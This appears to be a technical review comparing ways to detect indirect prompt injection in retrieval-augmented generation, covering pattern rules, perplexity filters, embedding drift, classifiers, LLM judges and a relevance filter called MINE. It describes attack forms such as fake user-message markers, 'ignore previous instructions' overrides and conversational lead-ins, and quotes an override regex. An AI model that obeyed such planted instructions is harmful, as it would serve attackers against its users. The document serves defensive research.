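# Training-free prompt injection detection for retrieval-augmented generation, compared with supervised classifiers and LLM judges

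## What does an injection filter in a retrieval system do, and how is it scored?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers each question with the help of passages fetched from a document collection or the web. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* so that a model could use facts missing from its weights, and an operator could update those facts by replacing documents. The operator often did not write those documents, and a language model has no reliable way to tell text it should use as information from instructions it should follow. Anyone who gets an instruction into a retrieved document therefore has a chance of steering the answer. This is called indirect prompt injection, and the planted instruction is called the payload.

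An injection filter checks retrieved text before the answering model reads it and removes anything that looks like an injected instruction. Training-free filters need no labelled examples of injections, supervised classifiers learn from large collections of them, and LLM judges use a second language model to decide whether the text contains one. Comparing these filters takes more care than comparing ordinary text classifiers, because attacks are rare and a filter can stop all of them while also removing the text that contains the answer.

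### From a question to an answer

*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026), which presents a filter of the same name, gives the example of a user who asks who designed the Oriental Courts. One retrieved page names the designer, then adds a request for a shoe advertisement, made to look like a new message from the user. Without a filter, the model writes the advertisement.

Long before anyone asks a question, the operator indexes the page along with every other document, cutting each one into passages and storing them in searchable form. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and used an encoder, a neural network that turns texts into vectors, so that texts with related meanings end up close together. Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026), in *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, used 512-word passages and BM25, a formula that scores a passage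 by the words it shares with the query. With either method, the request for a shoe advertisement is stored as ordinary passage text, just like the designer's name.

When the question arrives, the retriever scores the stored passages against it and returns the best few, typically five or ten. Some systems rerank a longer list of candidates before choosing the final few. The shoe page ranks high because the rest of it is about the Oriental Courts. Ghadamyari and Habibi took 1,000 questions and planted payloads in copies of the matching forum pages. Their retriever returned the attacked page for 986 of the questions.

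The system then joins its own instructions, the question and the chosen passages into a prompt. In *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences in RAG, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) write the answer as y = F(q, R(q, D), P), where q is the question, R(q, D) the passages retrieved from the collection D, P the operator's instructions and F the answering model. The formula lists the three inputs separately, but the model receives them as one string. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reported that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, said that models process everything as a single sequence of tokens and that no dependable mechanism gives one part of it less authority than another.

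Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4-based chat assistant and on code-completion tools. They found that instructions on a web page could take effect even when human visitors could not see them. They also noted that an attacker can use search-engine optimisation to get a page retrieved. Their list of possible harms includes data theft, fraud and undisclosed advertising, so the shoe example is mild but plausible.

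A page that simply gave the wrong designer would be a different attack, called corpus poisoning. According to Phan and colleagues, poisoning changes the answer to a query, while injection changes the task. A filter that looks for instructions isn't designed to catch false statements.

The point at which a filter runs affects what information it has. At indexing, it reads each document once, however many queries follow, but it has no question to compare the text with, so it cannot detect that a passage about shoes is irrelevant to a question about the Oriental Courts. Just before the prompt is built, it has the question and the fewest passages to read, but each passage it removes leaves the prompt one short. Between those two points, it can screen the longer candidate list, and the next-best passages can replace any it removes.

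Ghadamyari and Habibi measured how much the filter's position matters, using machine-written clickbait in place of planted instructions. When two thirds of the candidate pages were fake, filtering the final ten left an average of 0.8 documents per query, and the model answered 23% of questions correctly, compared with 28% with no filter. Filtering the candidates before selecting the final ten raised accuracy to 83%, but required about three filter calls for every document delivered. One hostile page among ten would do far less damage, so the result applies mainly to heavily contaminated collections.

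The operator also has to decide what the system does when the filter flags a passage. It can drop the passage, cut only the offending span (a sentence-sized piece), or stop and ask a person. Ghadamyari and Habibi drop passages with high scores, but keep those with middling scores and prompt the model to include a citation for every sentence of its answer.

### Three kinds of filter

A training-free detector computes a score from some property that its builder expects injections to have. It may match the text against known attack phrases, measure how improbable the wording is under a language model, or measure how far a sentence strays from the question. MINE uses relevance. It keeps the spans that fit the question and one another, and drops the shoe request because it fits neither. This is a way of selecting evidence that removes payloads as a side effect. Training-free detectors are appealing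 because nobody has to collect attacks before using them.

A supervised classifier learns to distinguish injected texts from benign ones using labelled examples. Given a passage, it returns the probability that the passage contains an injection. Most of these classifiers are small by current standards. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compares fifteen released detectors with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, including Meta's Prompt Guard models. Whether a classifier detects the shoe request depends a good deal on whether its training texts included something similar in a similar setting.

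An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to decide whether a text contains an injection. Liu showed two such models the user's request together with the text and asked whether the text was meant to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the first word of the reply. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), a study of injections in legal contracts, prompted two Claude models with a two-part test of an instruction's target and its effect. A judge can in principle recognize that a request for an advertisement is addressed to the machine and does not belong in an article about a building, but this requires running a much larger model over every passage.

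These families are less distinct than their names suggest. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tests a half-billion-parameter model with the same prompt before and after fine-tuning on labelled cases, so the two versions differ only in the labelled data used to train the second.

### What "training-free" leaves open

Here, a filter is training-free if its builder fits no model on labelled injections. Phan and colleagues use the term in roughly this sense for MINE, which needs no labelled attacks, fine-tuning or extra calls to a language model. A filter that meets this definition can still use a good deal of knowledge from other sources.

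A training-free filter can get some of its knowledge from a pretrained encoder. MINE uses a released encoder, bge-large-en-v1.5, to place the question and spans in the same space. If the encoder puts shoe advertisements and architecture close together, the filter has little basis for telling them apart. A list of attack phrases supplies knowledge more directly. It requires no model training, but someone has to read attacks to write it, and it becomes outdated when attackers change their wording.

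Labelled attacks can also influence a filter through its settings, which is less obvious. *PVDetector* (2026), a paper on detecting injections against single-purpose agents, sets thresholds on 100 benign queries so that at most 1% of them raise an alarm. This requires examples of normal traffic but no attacks. Phan and colleagues did use labelled attacks, though to set one parameter rather than millions of weights. The parameter controls how strongly MINE penalises spans that stand apart from the rest, and they chose its value by looking at results on attacked questions. With the penalty at zero, 12.0% of attacks succeeded on average over five attack types, compared with 0.5% at the chosen value of 0.4. They kept that value for all later experiments, including those on other datasets, which is some protection against having tuned the filter to a single test.

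In its broadest sense, "training-free" includes using a released model that someone else trained to make judgements. Ghadamyari and Habibi use decision models, which take a text and a question with a fixed set of answers and return a score for each answer without generating any tokens. They ask Kev-4B, a decision model with four billion parameters, whether a passage instructs an AI. They use the model exactly as its developers released it, so an operator doesn't have to train anything. However, the developers did train it on judgement tasks, and an operator would have to ask them whether those tasks included detecting injections.

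Asking what would make a filter out of date seems more useful than asking whether it counts as training-free. A phrase list misses attacks that use new phrasing. A threshold set on benign text becomes miscalibrated when the documents change. A setting chosen on text containing attacks may fail when the style of attack changes. Critics point to the same weakness in supervised classifiers, though it is presumably smaller here.

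### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

Most filters score each text and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of injected texts that a filter flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign texts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. In Ghadamyari and Habibi's tests, lowering Kev's threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 cut the share of queries on which the attack succeeded from 16.8% to 10.2%, but raised the FPR from 2.2% to 27.4%.

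An FPR depends on the benign texts used to measure it. That 2.2% is 4 false positives on 186 hard negatives, which are harmless pages that look like injections because they give instructions to a human reader. The rate might be lower on ordinary pages. A low rate on one kind of text also does not guarantee a low rate on another. Liu found that ProtectAI v2, a widely used classifier, flags 0.5% of educational web pages but 30.1% of the outputs that office, travel and banking tools return to an AI agent. PIGuard, another classifier, gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a message that said only that a password had been updated.

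AUROC summarizes a filter's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the filter gives a randomly chosen injected text a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ordering. It is useful for comparing inputs or models. For example, Kev reaches 0.94 when it reads a page's HTML and 0.87 when it reads the plain text. But an operator has to pick one threshold, and AUROC can be high even when no threshold is acceptable. Suppose 5% of benign passages score above every injection and the other 95% score below every injection. The AUROC is 0.95, but a threshold that flags only 1% of benign passages would sit above every injection and catch none of them. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes ranking quality from the quality of decisions to allow or block, and recommends looking at both.

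To measure TPR at 1% FPR, the tester sets the threshold so that 1% of benign texts raise an alarm, then reports the share of injections caught. Liu argues that performance at low false positive rates is what matters, since a deployed filter sees far more benign text than injected text. He sets his thresholds on the same benign texts he uses for evaluation, which he acknowledges favours the detectors, because an operator must fix the threshold in advance. Doing so with a small calibration set is imprecise. If a threshold is accepted when at most one of 100 benign queries raises an alarm, a threshold with a true FPR of 3% would still pass about one time in five.

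### What a 1% false-positive rate means in use

Suppose a system screens 10,000 passages and 10 of them carry payloads. A filter with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% catches 9 of the 10. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 benign passages, which is about 100. Of the 109 or so alarms, 9 are real, or about 8%. That share is the filter's precision:

precision = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

where p is the proportion of passages that carry payloads, here 0.001. A perfect TPR would lift the precision only to about 9%. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% would lift it to 47%. At these proportions nearly all of the gain comes from fewer false alarms.

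This doesn't show up on test sets because injections are common in them. One of Liu's test sets contains 1,200 benign and 2,435 injected texts, and the same hypothetical filter would have a precision above 99% on it. Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is therefore inflated too and also depends on the filter's threshold.

False alarms also accumulate within a query. If a filter has an FPR of 1% per passage, the retriever returns ten passages, and errors are independent, the filter will flag at least one passage in about 9.6% of clean queries (1 − 0.99^10). Scoring smaller units raises the rate further. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector that slides a window along a document and flags the whole document if any window raises an alarm. A 2,000-word document gives 402 windows, so a 1% FPR per window becomes 98% per document. Holding the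 document's FPR to 1% would require an FPR per window of roughly 0.0025%.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but real errors tend to cluster, since a filter that wrongly flags one page of a manual will probably flag the next. In Liu's results, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of 339 benign tool outputs, which came from 97 tasks, or about 3.5 outputs per task. If errors were independent, about 70% of tasks at that average would have at least one flagged output; the measured figure was 59.8%. The formula therefore overstates the damage here, partly because tasks vary in length, but even the measured rate is too high for the filter to be useful.

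The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. Liu counts an agent's task as lost if the filter flags any benign output. If a RAG system retrieves ten passages and drops only the flagged one, nine remain, and often one of them will contain the answer. A false alarm does the most harm when only one passage contains the needed fact, such as an architect's name.

### Blocking the attack and answering the question

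TPR and FPR measure the filter alone, while the attack success rate (ASR) measures the whole system. ASR is the share of attacked queries on which the answering model follows the payload's instructions. In the running example, that is the share of answers that advertise shoes. Shire and Kim (2026) object in *PIDS-Bench* that ASR mixes the filter's ability to detect a payload with how readily the answering model follows one. Ghadamyari and Habibi's results support this objection. On the same queries with no filter, they measured an ASR of 27.9% with an 8-billion-parameter answering model and 57.4% with a 70-billion-parameter one, so a filter tested only with the smaller model would look safer than it is.

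Papers also count successful attacks differently. Ghadamyari and Habibi count only queries for which the retriever returned the attacked page, and they detect success by searching the answer for telltale strings or a change of language. A language model audited those successes and judged 93.5% to 95.5% of them genuine. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injected web pages, gives its adaptive attacker several attempts and counts the case as a success if any attempt works. Shire and Kim define success as getting past the detector, whatever the model does next. ASR figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the set-ups match.

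ASR doesn't measure whether the user got a correct answer, so testers also report answer accuracy, the share of queries that the model answers correctly. Accuracy can't be calculated from ASR, because a model can answer a question correctly and obey the payload in the same response. When Phan and colleagues tested an undefended 70-billion-parameter model with plainly worded payloads, it answered 70.3% of questions correctly and obeyed 37.2% of payloads. These add up to 107.5%, so at least 7.5% of responses must have done both.

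The opposite failure, in which a filter stops attacks but also stops the model from answering correctly, is more serious for judging filters. Phan and colleagues tested INDIRECT-PIA, a supervised filter that finds and removes injected text, against payloads that follow a natural-sounding conversational lead-in. The attack success rate was 0.00%, but the same 70-billion-parameter model answered only 4.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 92.5% when there was no attack. An attacker who only wanted to keep the architect's name from the user would have succeeded. MINE let through 0.14% of the same attacks and kept accuracy at 92.2%, yet a ranking by attack success rate alone would have put INDIRECT-PIA first.

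Accuracy on clean queries should be reported separately, because most users never meet an attack but are still affected by the filter's mistakes. Ghadamyari and Habibi report a slightly weaker measure, the share of clean questions for which the model's answer addresses the question, whether or not it is correct. With no filter, this share was 87.3%. Laya, a small decision model that drops 19.9% of hard negatives, lowered it to 79.0%. With Kev at a threshold of 0.5, it rose to 89.2%, perhaps because Kev removed some pages that had been written to outrank the relevant ones.

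## How can text be scored for injection without labelled examples?

The simplest detectors use only the text of a passage, so they can run when passages are indexed. MINE and a similar filter, RAGDefender, also use the question or the other retrieved passages. Text-only detectors need a property that separates injections from ordinary text. Pattern rules and attack lists rely on new attacks resembling old ones, and perplexity filters rely on attacks being gibberish. Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection relies on an injection moving a text's meaning away from that of a clean version, but despite its name, it is trained on labelled attacks.

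### Pattern rules

Most pattern rules are regular expressions, which each match a set of strings. For example, `ignore (all )?(previous|prior) instructions` matches four phrases. A detector runs a list of these expressions over a passage and flags it if any match. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes a typical detector, which first standardises the text by unifying Unicode variants, collapsing whitespace and decoding encoded segments. It then looks for attempts to override instructions, give the model a new role or extract its system prompt. Some rules look for keywords near each other instead of an exact phrase. Depending on the confidence assigned to the match, the system passes the text on with a warning, replaces the matching segment with a placeholder, or blocks the text.

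Rules can also contribute points to a score. The rule library in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* assigns 3.6 points to an attempt to override earlier instructions, 3.1 to a fake role marker such as "system:", 2.8 to a request to encode or hide something, and 1.2 to a new role for the model. Some combinations add extra points. "Ignore all previous instructions", followed by a request to encrypt a secret word into base64, gets 3.6 for the override, 2.8 for the encoding and 2.0 for the combination, or 8.4 in total. A text that discusses prompt injection but shows no sign of attempting it loses about a point.

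An operator can see exactly which rules fired and, just as easily, what the rules leave out. For example, the role-marker rules cover system, developer, assistant and tool messages, so a payload disguised as a new user message, like the shoe request, would match none of them.

How many injections the rules catch depends heavily on the attacker's wording. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the pattern rules of prompt-shield, an open-source detector, on 8,276 attacks from three published benchmarks. The rules caught about 92% of explicit overrides but only 35% to 45% of subtler injections with no override keywords. On another public dataset, from the company deepset, they had an F1 of 0.033, which corresponds to a recall of about 2%. Munirathinam develops prompt-shield, so these results aren't independent, but a developer has little reason to understate a tool's recall.

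In exchange, narrow rules rarely flag benign text. Munirathinam's rules flagged 0.9% of the 339 texts in NotInject, a benchmark of harmless texts that contain words typical of attacks. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* reports even fewer false alarms for a set of five regular expressions, which flagged 2 of 683 commercial contracts and none of 510 public ones. They matched two of nine payloads, a recall of 22.2%, but none of the eleven trained detectors in the study beat them on both recall and false alarms. The 86-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 23.9% of the injections in the public contracts with its threshold set for a 1% FPR. The recall of the five expressions could easily change with different payloads, since only nine were tested.

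Looser rules can make detection much worse. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* reports an experiment that added yes/no flags for suspicious phrases to a trained classifier based on word frequencies. On a test that used NotInject for its benign texts, TPR at 1% FPR fell from 23.2% to 1.1%. The flags presumably matched harmless texts that mentioned things like system prompts, and raised their scores above those of the real injections. In a document collection, the texts most likely to be wrongly flagged are security bulletins, prompt-writing tutorials and software manuals that quote role markers. The rules take very little compute, because string matching needs no model.

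### Similarity to known attacks

An attack list stores whole examples, which the system uses to find texts with a similar meaning. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The operator collects known attacks from public datasets and security tests, turns each into a vector with an encoder, and stores the vectors. The system encodes each incoming text the same way and flags it if its similarity to any stored attack exceeds a threshold. Most systems use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The operator adjusts the threshold to get an acceptable FPR and adds new attacks as they appear.

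Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, combined such a list with pattern rules. Their system classifies network traffic with the help of retrieved records of past traffic, and it scores each record as follows:

score = 0.5 × (1 if any pattern matches, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × (highest cosine similarity to a stored injection)

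A record that matches a pattern and has a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.8. If the attacker rewords the payload so that no pattern matches but the similarity stays the same, the score falls to 0.3. The system uses the score to move suspicious records down the ranking but never removes them.

The system reacted strongly to three payloads with blunt wording, such as a claim of administrator authority, and much less to one in natural language and one in an HTML comment. Detecting the blunt ones didn't help. With the administrator payload in one of five retrieved records, the defence lowered the system's F1 for classifying traffic from 0.240 to 0.161. Apurba and colleagues attribute the drop to the reranking, which also changed the order of the four clean records. The payload alone had changed only 2.4% of the classifications, so the defence did more harm than the attack.

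The check was fast. All of the system's retrieval defences together took about 5 milliseconds per query, after 35 milliseconds for embedding, while the language model took almost 1.9 seconds to answer. A RAG system that uses vector search has already embedded its passages, so it only has to compare them with the list. However, the vector of a 500-word passage mostly reflects its main topic, and a single planted sentence may barely change it. Embedding each sentence separately should help, but it requires many more encoder calls.

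Phrase lists and attack lists both depend on someone having already found the attacks, but they differ in how far they generalise. A regular expression covers only the variations its writer thought of. *Detection Method for Prompt Injection* (2025) extends this by reducing words to their base forms and checking them against lists of synonyms, so that "disregarded" could match "ignore". An encoder may also recognise a paraphrase of a whole sentence. But as Munirathinam points out, comparison with stored attacks can't catch an attack whose meaning is new. For example, a polite injected request to recommend some shoes is much closer to ordinary advertising than to a demand to ignore all instructions.

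Munirathinam measured how broader matching affects recall and false positives. One detector in prompt-shield adapts a method for comparing gene sequences, giving partial credit when a word of similar meaning replaces the expected one. Adding it to the pattern rules raised F1 on the deepset collection from 0.033 to 0.378, equivalent to a recall of about 23%, with no new false alarms on that collection's 56 benign texts. On NotInject, it raised the FPR from 0.9% to 3.8%. Munirathinam also combined it with the pattern rules and a detector that looks for changes in writing style, and tested the combination on 50 generated business documents, 30 of them with paraphrased payloads. The combination caught 22 of the 30, and the reported F1 of 0.815 implies that it also flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents. The style detector caught none of the 30 payloads, although on its own it had scored a perfect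 F1 on synthetic documents that Munirathinam had built.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) gives the standard formula:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

Here N is the number of tokens, p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all N tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10, the same as if each token were drawn at random from ten equally likely tokens. A perplexity filter flags texts above a threshold. It needs a pretrained language model and some benign text to set the threshold, but no examples of attacks.

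Suppose a passage has 200 tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, and an attacker adds 20 tokens of gibberish with a probability of 0.0001 each. The gibberish alone has a perplexity of 10,000, but the perplexity of the whole passage only rises from 10 to about 19. A table of figures could easily raise it by as much. A windowed filter avoids this dilution by calculating perplexity separately for short stretches of text and using the highest value. With a window of 20 tokens, the passage scores 10,000.

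If the attacker instead adds a clear English sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.05, the whole passage has a perplexity of 10.7 and the sentence's own window has a perplexity of 20. To catch it, a windowed filter would have to flag every window with a perplexity of 20 or more, which would include most web addresses. The change of subject might make the first few words less predictable, but this effect soon fades. Perplexity depends on how predictable the wording is, and a request for a shoe advertisement is ordinary English.

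Researchers introduced these perplexity filters in 2023 against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Zou and colleagues had developed a new attack that used an optimiser to find a suffix of about 20 tokens, usually gibberish, that made models comply. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild et al., 2023) tested whole-text and windowed filters on this attack with five models of roughly 7 billion parameters. Each threshold was the highest perplexity found in a set of harmful requests without suffixes. Both filters caught practically every attack. The whole-text filter also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary user instructions, and the windowed filter flagged an average of 8.9%, with 16.2% for one model.

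Jain and colleagues concluded that losing about one benign request in ten would be untenable, and suggested sending suspicious prompts to other defences instead of discarding them. Alon and Kamfonas also found that year that perplexity alone could produce a high false positive rate, according to *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks on generative models.

A later test on retrieved text gave better results, but only for the same kind of attack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes attacks on Google's Gemini models through emails that the models retrieve. Some of the attacks were unreadable strings produced by an optimiser, and a perplexity filter caught 68% to 90% of these at an FPR of 1% or less. The best window size, 20 tokens, gave a TPR of 90.5% at an FPR of 0.5%. The filter performed poorly against attacks in readable language.

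This is a serious gap for indirect injection, because plainly worded payloads often work, as Phan and colleagues found. Attackers who use an optimiser can also make it favour more fluent text. When Jain and colleagues tried this, almost all the attacks passed the whole-text filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one, and by then the attack had lost most of its effectiveness. They used the optimisers available in 2023, so that last result may not hold for newer ones.

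Benign text can also have high perplexity. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* mentions code, web addresses and mathematics, and warns that one threshold may not suit every topic. The language model matters too. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to recognise machine-written text, found that GPT-2 performed worse than a larger model with more varied training data, particularly on multilingual text. It attributed this to GPT-2's less reliable probabilities outside English. An operator with documents in several languages would probably need a multilingual model and separate thresholds.

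A perplexity filter has to run a language model over the whole passage but doesn't have to generate anything. This makes it slower than string matching but, with a small model, much faster than asking a large one for a judgement. It may add almost no computation if the answering model supplies the probabilities, since that model already calculates them while processing the prompt. The check then finishes after the model has read the injection but before it has written an answer, which is early enough to stop the attack. *Broken-Token* (2025) covers two methods that need little computation: an earlier one that replaces the neural network with a lookup table of short token sequences, and its own check for encoded text, which only counts characters per token.

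### Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection

In January 2026, Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, proposed a method known as ZEDD that compares two versions of a text. One is the text under suspicion and the other is a clean counterpart. An encoder f turns both into vectors, and the drift between them is one minus their cosine similarity:

drift(x, x′) = 1 − f(x) · f(x′) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(x′)‖)

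The idea is that an injection changes what a text means, so an injected text should differ more from its clean version than another clean text would.

Sekar and colleagues describe ZEDD as training-free and say that it needs no prior knowledge of attack types, but they fine-tune the encoder on about 12,000 labelled pairs of texts. A pair is labelled "similar" if both texts are clean and "not similar" if one is injected. Fine-tuning took 15 to 18 minutes per encoder on an Nvidia B200, a high-end data-centre GPU. They acknowledge that the method is zero-shot only after this step. By the definition used here, ZEDD is a supervised classifier that takes pairs of texts as input. Its results are also weak evidence of how well it detects unfamiliar attacks, because the training and test pairs came from the same dataset and covered the same five attack categories.

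That dataset was LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft collection of emails written to attack an AI email assistant. Sekar and colleagues removed duplicates and emails in other languages, then had GPT-3.5 assign each remaining email to a category and rewrite it without the attack. They also generated pairs of clean texts, which brought the total to about 172,000 pairs, half of them containing an injection. They tested on 51,603 of these.

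ZEDD sets its threshold without labels by fitting two overlapping bell curves to the drift scores and assuming that the one centred on lower scores represents clean pairs. It then adjusts the threshold to keep the estimated false positive rate below 3% and flag about 50% of all pairs. The 50% target matches the share of injected pairs in the test set. In live traffic, where perhaps one passage in a thousand contains an injection, there would be too few injections to form a second curve, and aiming for 50% would push the threshold as low as the false positive limit allowed.

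The table below shows the results for the four encoders. The last column is the false positive rate (FPR), calculated from the reported precision and recall, given that half of the test pairs contained injections.

| Encoder | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Reported FPR | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 90.75% | 99.65% | 81.78% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.32% | 95.85% | 94.75% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
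| Mistral 7B | 95.55% | 96.58% | 94.45% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 95.46% | 96.27% | 94.52% | 2.2% | 3.7% |

The FPR of less than 3% in the paper's abstract is an average, and Llama 3's reported FPR is higher. The implied FPRs are above 3% for three of the four encoders and agree with the reported accuracy, so the error is probably in the reported FPRs. Sentence-BERT reportedly flagged at least 86.2% of the attacks in every category, so its reported overall recall of 81.78% is impossible if both figures come from the same run. If one passage in a thousand carried a payload, Mistral's recall and implied FPR would mean that fewer than 3% of the passages it flagged contained one.

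The "clean" texts can also still contain the attacker's instruction, as they do in four of the five examples that Sekar and colleagues print, one from each attack category. In one of these, GPT-3.5 removed some exclamation marks and a claim about administrative authority but left the request to email a given address. An encoder trained on such pairs may be learning to recognise the wording around an attacker's instruction, such as emphasis or claims of authority, or how much GPT-3.5 changed the text. It might then classify a plain request to send an email as clean.

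Testing took less than eight minutes on the same type of GPU, or about 9 milliseconds per pair. That excludes the time needed to produce the clean counterpart, which a live retrieval system doesn't have. The system could have a language model rewrite every passage, but this would take at least as much computation as having the model judge the passage. If the rewriting worked, the system could give the clean version to the answering model and skip the comparison. ZEDD might still suit a collection that keeps a trusted earlier version of each document to check edits against. But new documents would have no earlier version, and a legitimate rewrite could be flagged as an injection.

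## Can keeping only the relevant text replace detection?

MINE keeps only the text that fits the question, whereas the detectors described so far check for signs of an attack. It can therefore drop a payload without identifying it as an attack.

The idea of keeping only the relevant text is older than prompt injection. *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents* (2018) describes a system that selects the few sentences needed to answer a question and shows only those to the answering model. On a version of SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, in which misleading sentences had been added to the paragraphs, the system beat the best earlier one by up to 13%. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends a similar defence against injection, in which one step only extracts text and a second writes the answer from the extracts. MINE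 selects the text with an encoder and some arithmetic, so it needs no extra calls to a language model.

### How MINE chooses spans

MINE runs after retrieval, on all the retrieved passages together. It splits the text at sentence boundaries and merges neighbouring sentences until every span has at least 50 characters. An encoder turns the question and each span into a vector of length 1. MINE then looks for the set of spans with the highest score:

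score = MI − α × Var

MI measures how well the set fits the question, and Var measures how scattered its spans are. Both depend on the set's centre, which is the average of its span vectors, rescaled to length 1:

MI = −½ log(1 − sim²)

Var = average squared distance between the spans and the centre

Here sim is the cosine similarity between the question and the centre. MI is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The formula is exact for two normally distributed quantities with a correlation of sim, and Phan and colleagues use it as an approximation. If the sentence naming the designer of the Oriental Courts has a similarity of 0.8 to the question, that sentence alone has an MI of −½ log(0.36), or about 0.51. A shoe request with a similarity of 0.3 has an MI of about 0.05. For single spans with positive similarities, MI and similarity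 give the same ranking.

The variance term matters when a payload resembles the question about as much as a useful sentence does. Suppose the designer's sentence has a similarity of 0.5 to the question, while the payload and a sentence about the courts' layout each have 0.3. The designer's sentence has a similarity of 0.8 to the layout sentence but only 0.1 to the payload. With α at its default of 0.4, the two pairs score as follows:

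| Pair | Similarity of centre to question | MI | Var | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer and layout | 0.422 | 0.098 | 0.103 | 0.057 |
| Designer and payload | 0.539 | 0.172 | 0.517 | −0.035 |

The method would choose the pair with the payload if it used MI alone. Averaging two unlike vectors partly cancels the parts unrelated to the question, so the centre ends up closer to the question than either span. The variance penalty reverses this choice, which may be why raising α from 0 to 0.4 cut the ASR so sharply in the experiment described earlier. The same change raised accuracy from 79.5% to 84.3%.

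The penalty isn't always large enough to exclude the payload. If the designer's sentence has a similarity of 0.8 and the other two have 0.4, the pair with the payload scores higher, at 0.325 against 0.214. Under these formulas, a more varied set always beats a tighter one with the same average similarity once the centre's similarity to the question passes about 0.67. The objective therefore doesn't rule out keeping an off-topic payload, and the case for MINE depends on its test results.

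Scoring every possible set would take too long, since even 20 spans have about a million subsets. MINE instead gives each span a weight, starting with equal weights that add up to 1, and calculates the score from weighted averages. It then adjusts the weights by projected gradient ascent, taking 20 small steps in the direction that raises the score fastest. After each step, it moves to the nearest weights that are non-negative and add up to 1.

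MINE keeps the k spans with the largest weights, where k is 5 for short contexts and 40 for long ones. It puts the span with the largest weight first, because language models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt. The final prompt contains the question, the chosen spans and an instruction to answer using only those spans.

### Results against fixed attacks

MINE never labels a passage as injected, so it has no TPR or FPR, and an operator who relied on it would not learn that a page in the collection contained an injection. Phan and colleagues evaluate it by ASR and answer accuracy, with Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Qwen3 (30 billion) and Llama 3.1 (70 billion) as the answering models.

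They tested five fixed attacks. The first is a bare instruction, and the second sets the instruction apart with escape characters. The third begins by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. The fourth imitates the end of the assistant's reply followed by a new user message, as the shoe request does. The fifth leads up to the instruction with natural-sounding conversation.

Two of the datasets, Inj-SQuAD and Inj-TriviaQA, come from *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). Each has 900 questions with documents, and GPT-4o wrote the payloads, which attempt phishing, advertising or propaganda. Phan and colleagues lengthened 694 of the Inj-SQuAD documents to an average of 4,032 words by having GPT-5.4-mini expand the text before and after the answer. They used the same 694 questions to test the short and long documents.

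The table shows accuracy and ASR for the 70-billion-parameter model, averaged over the five attacks.

| Defence | Inj-SQuAD, short | Inj-SQuAD, long | Inj-TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% / 70.5% | 29.9% / 75.5% | 40.1% / 68.2% |
| Spotlight | 45.2% / 56.6% | 41.2% / 58.0% | 46.0% / 54.8% |
| Sandwich | 68.2% / 29.4% | 69.9% / 25.5% | 71.6% / 26.9% |
| MELON | 30.2% / 14.2% | 22.7% / 11.5% | 31.1% / 12.5% |
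| RAGDefender | 37.4% / 52.3% | 23.4% / 81.0% | 51.5% / 53.8% |
| INDIRECT-PIA | 69.0% / 0.0% | 72.1% / 0.0% | 78.7% / 0.0% |
| MINE | 91.9% / 0.6% | 89.3% / 0.4% | 94.0% / 0.5% |

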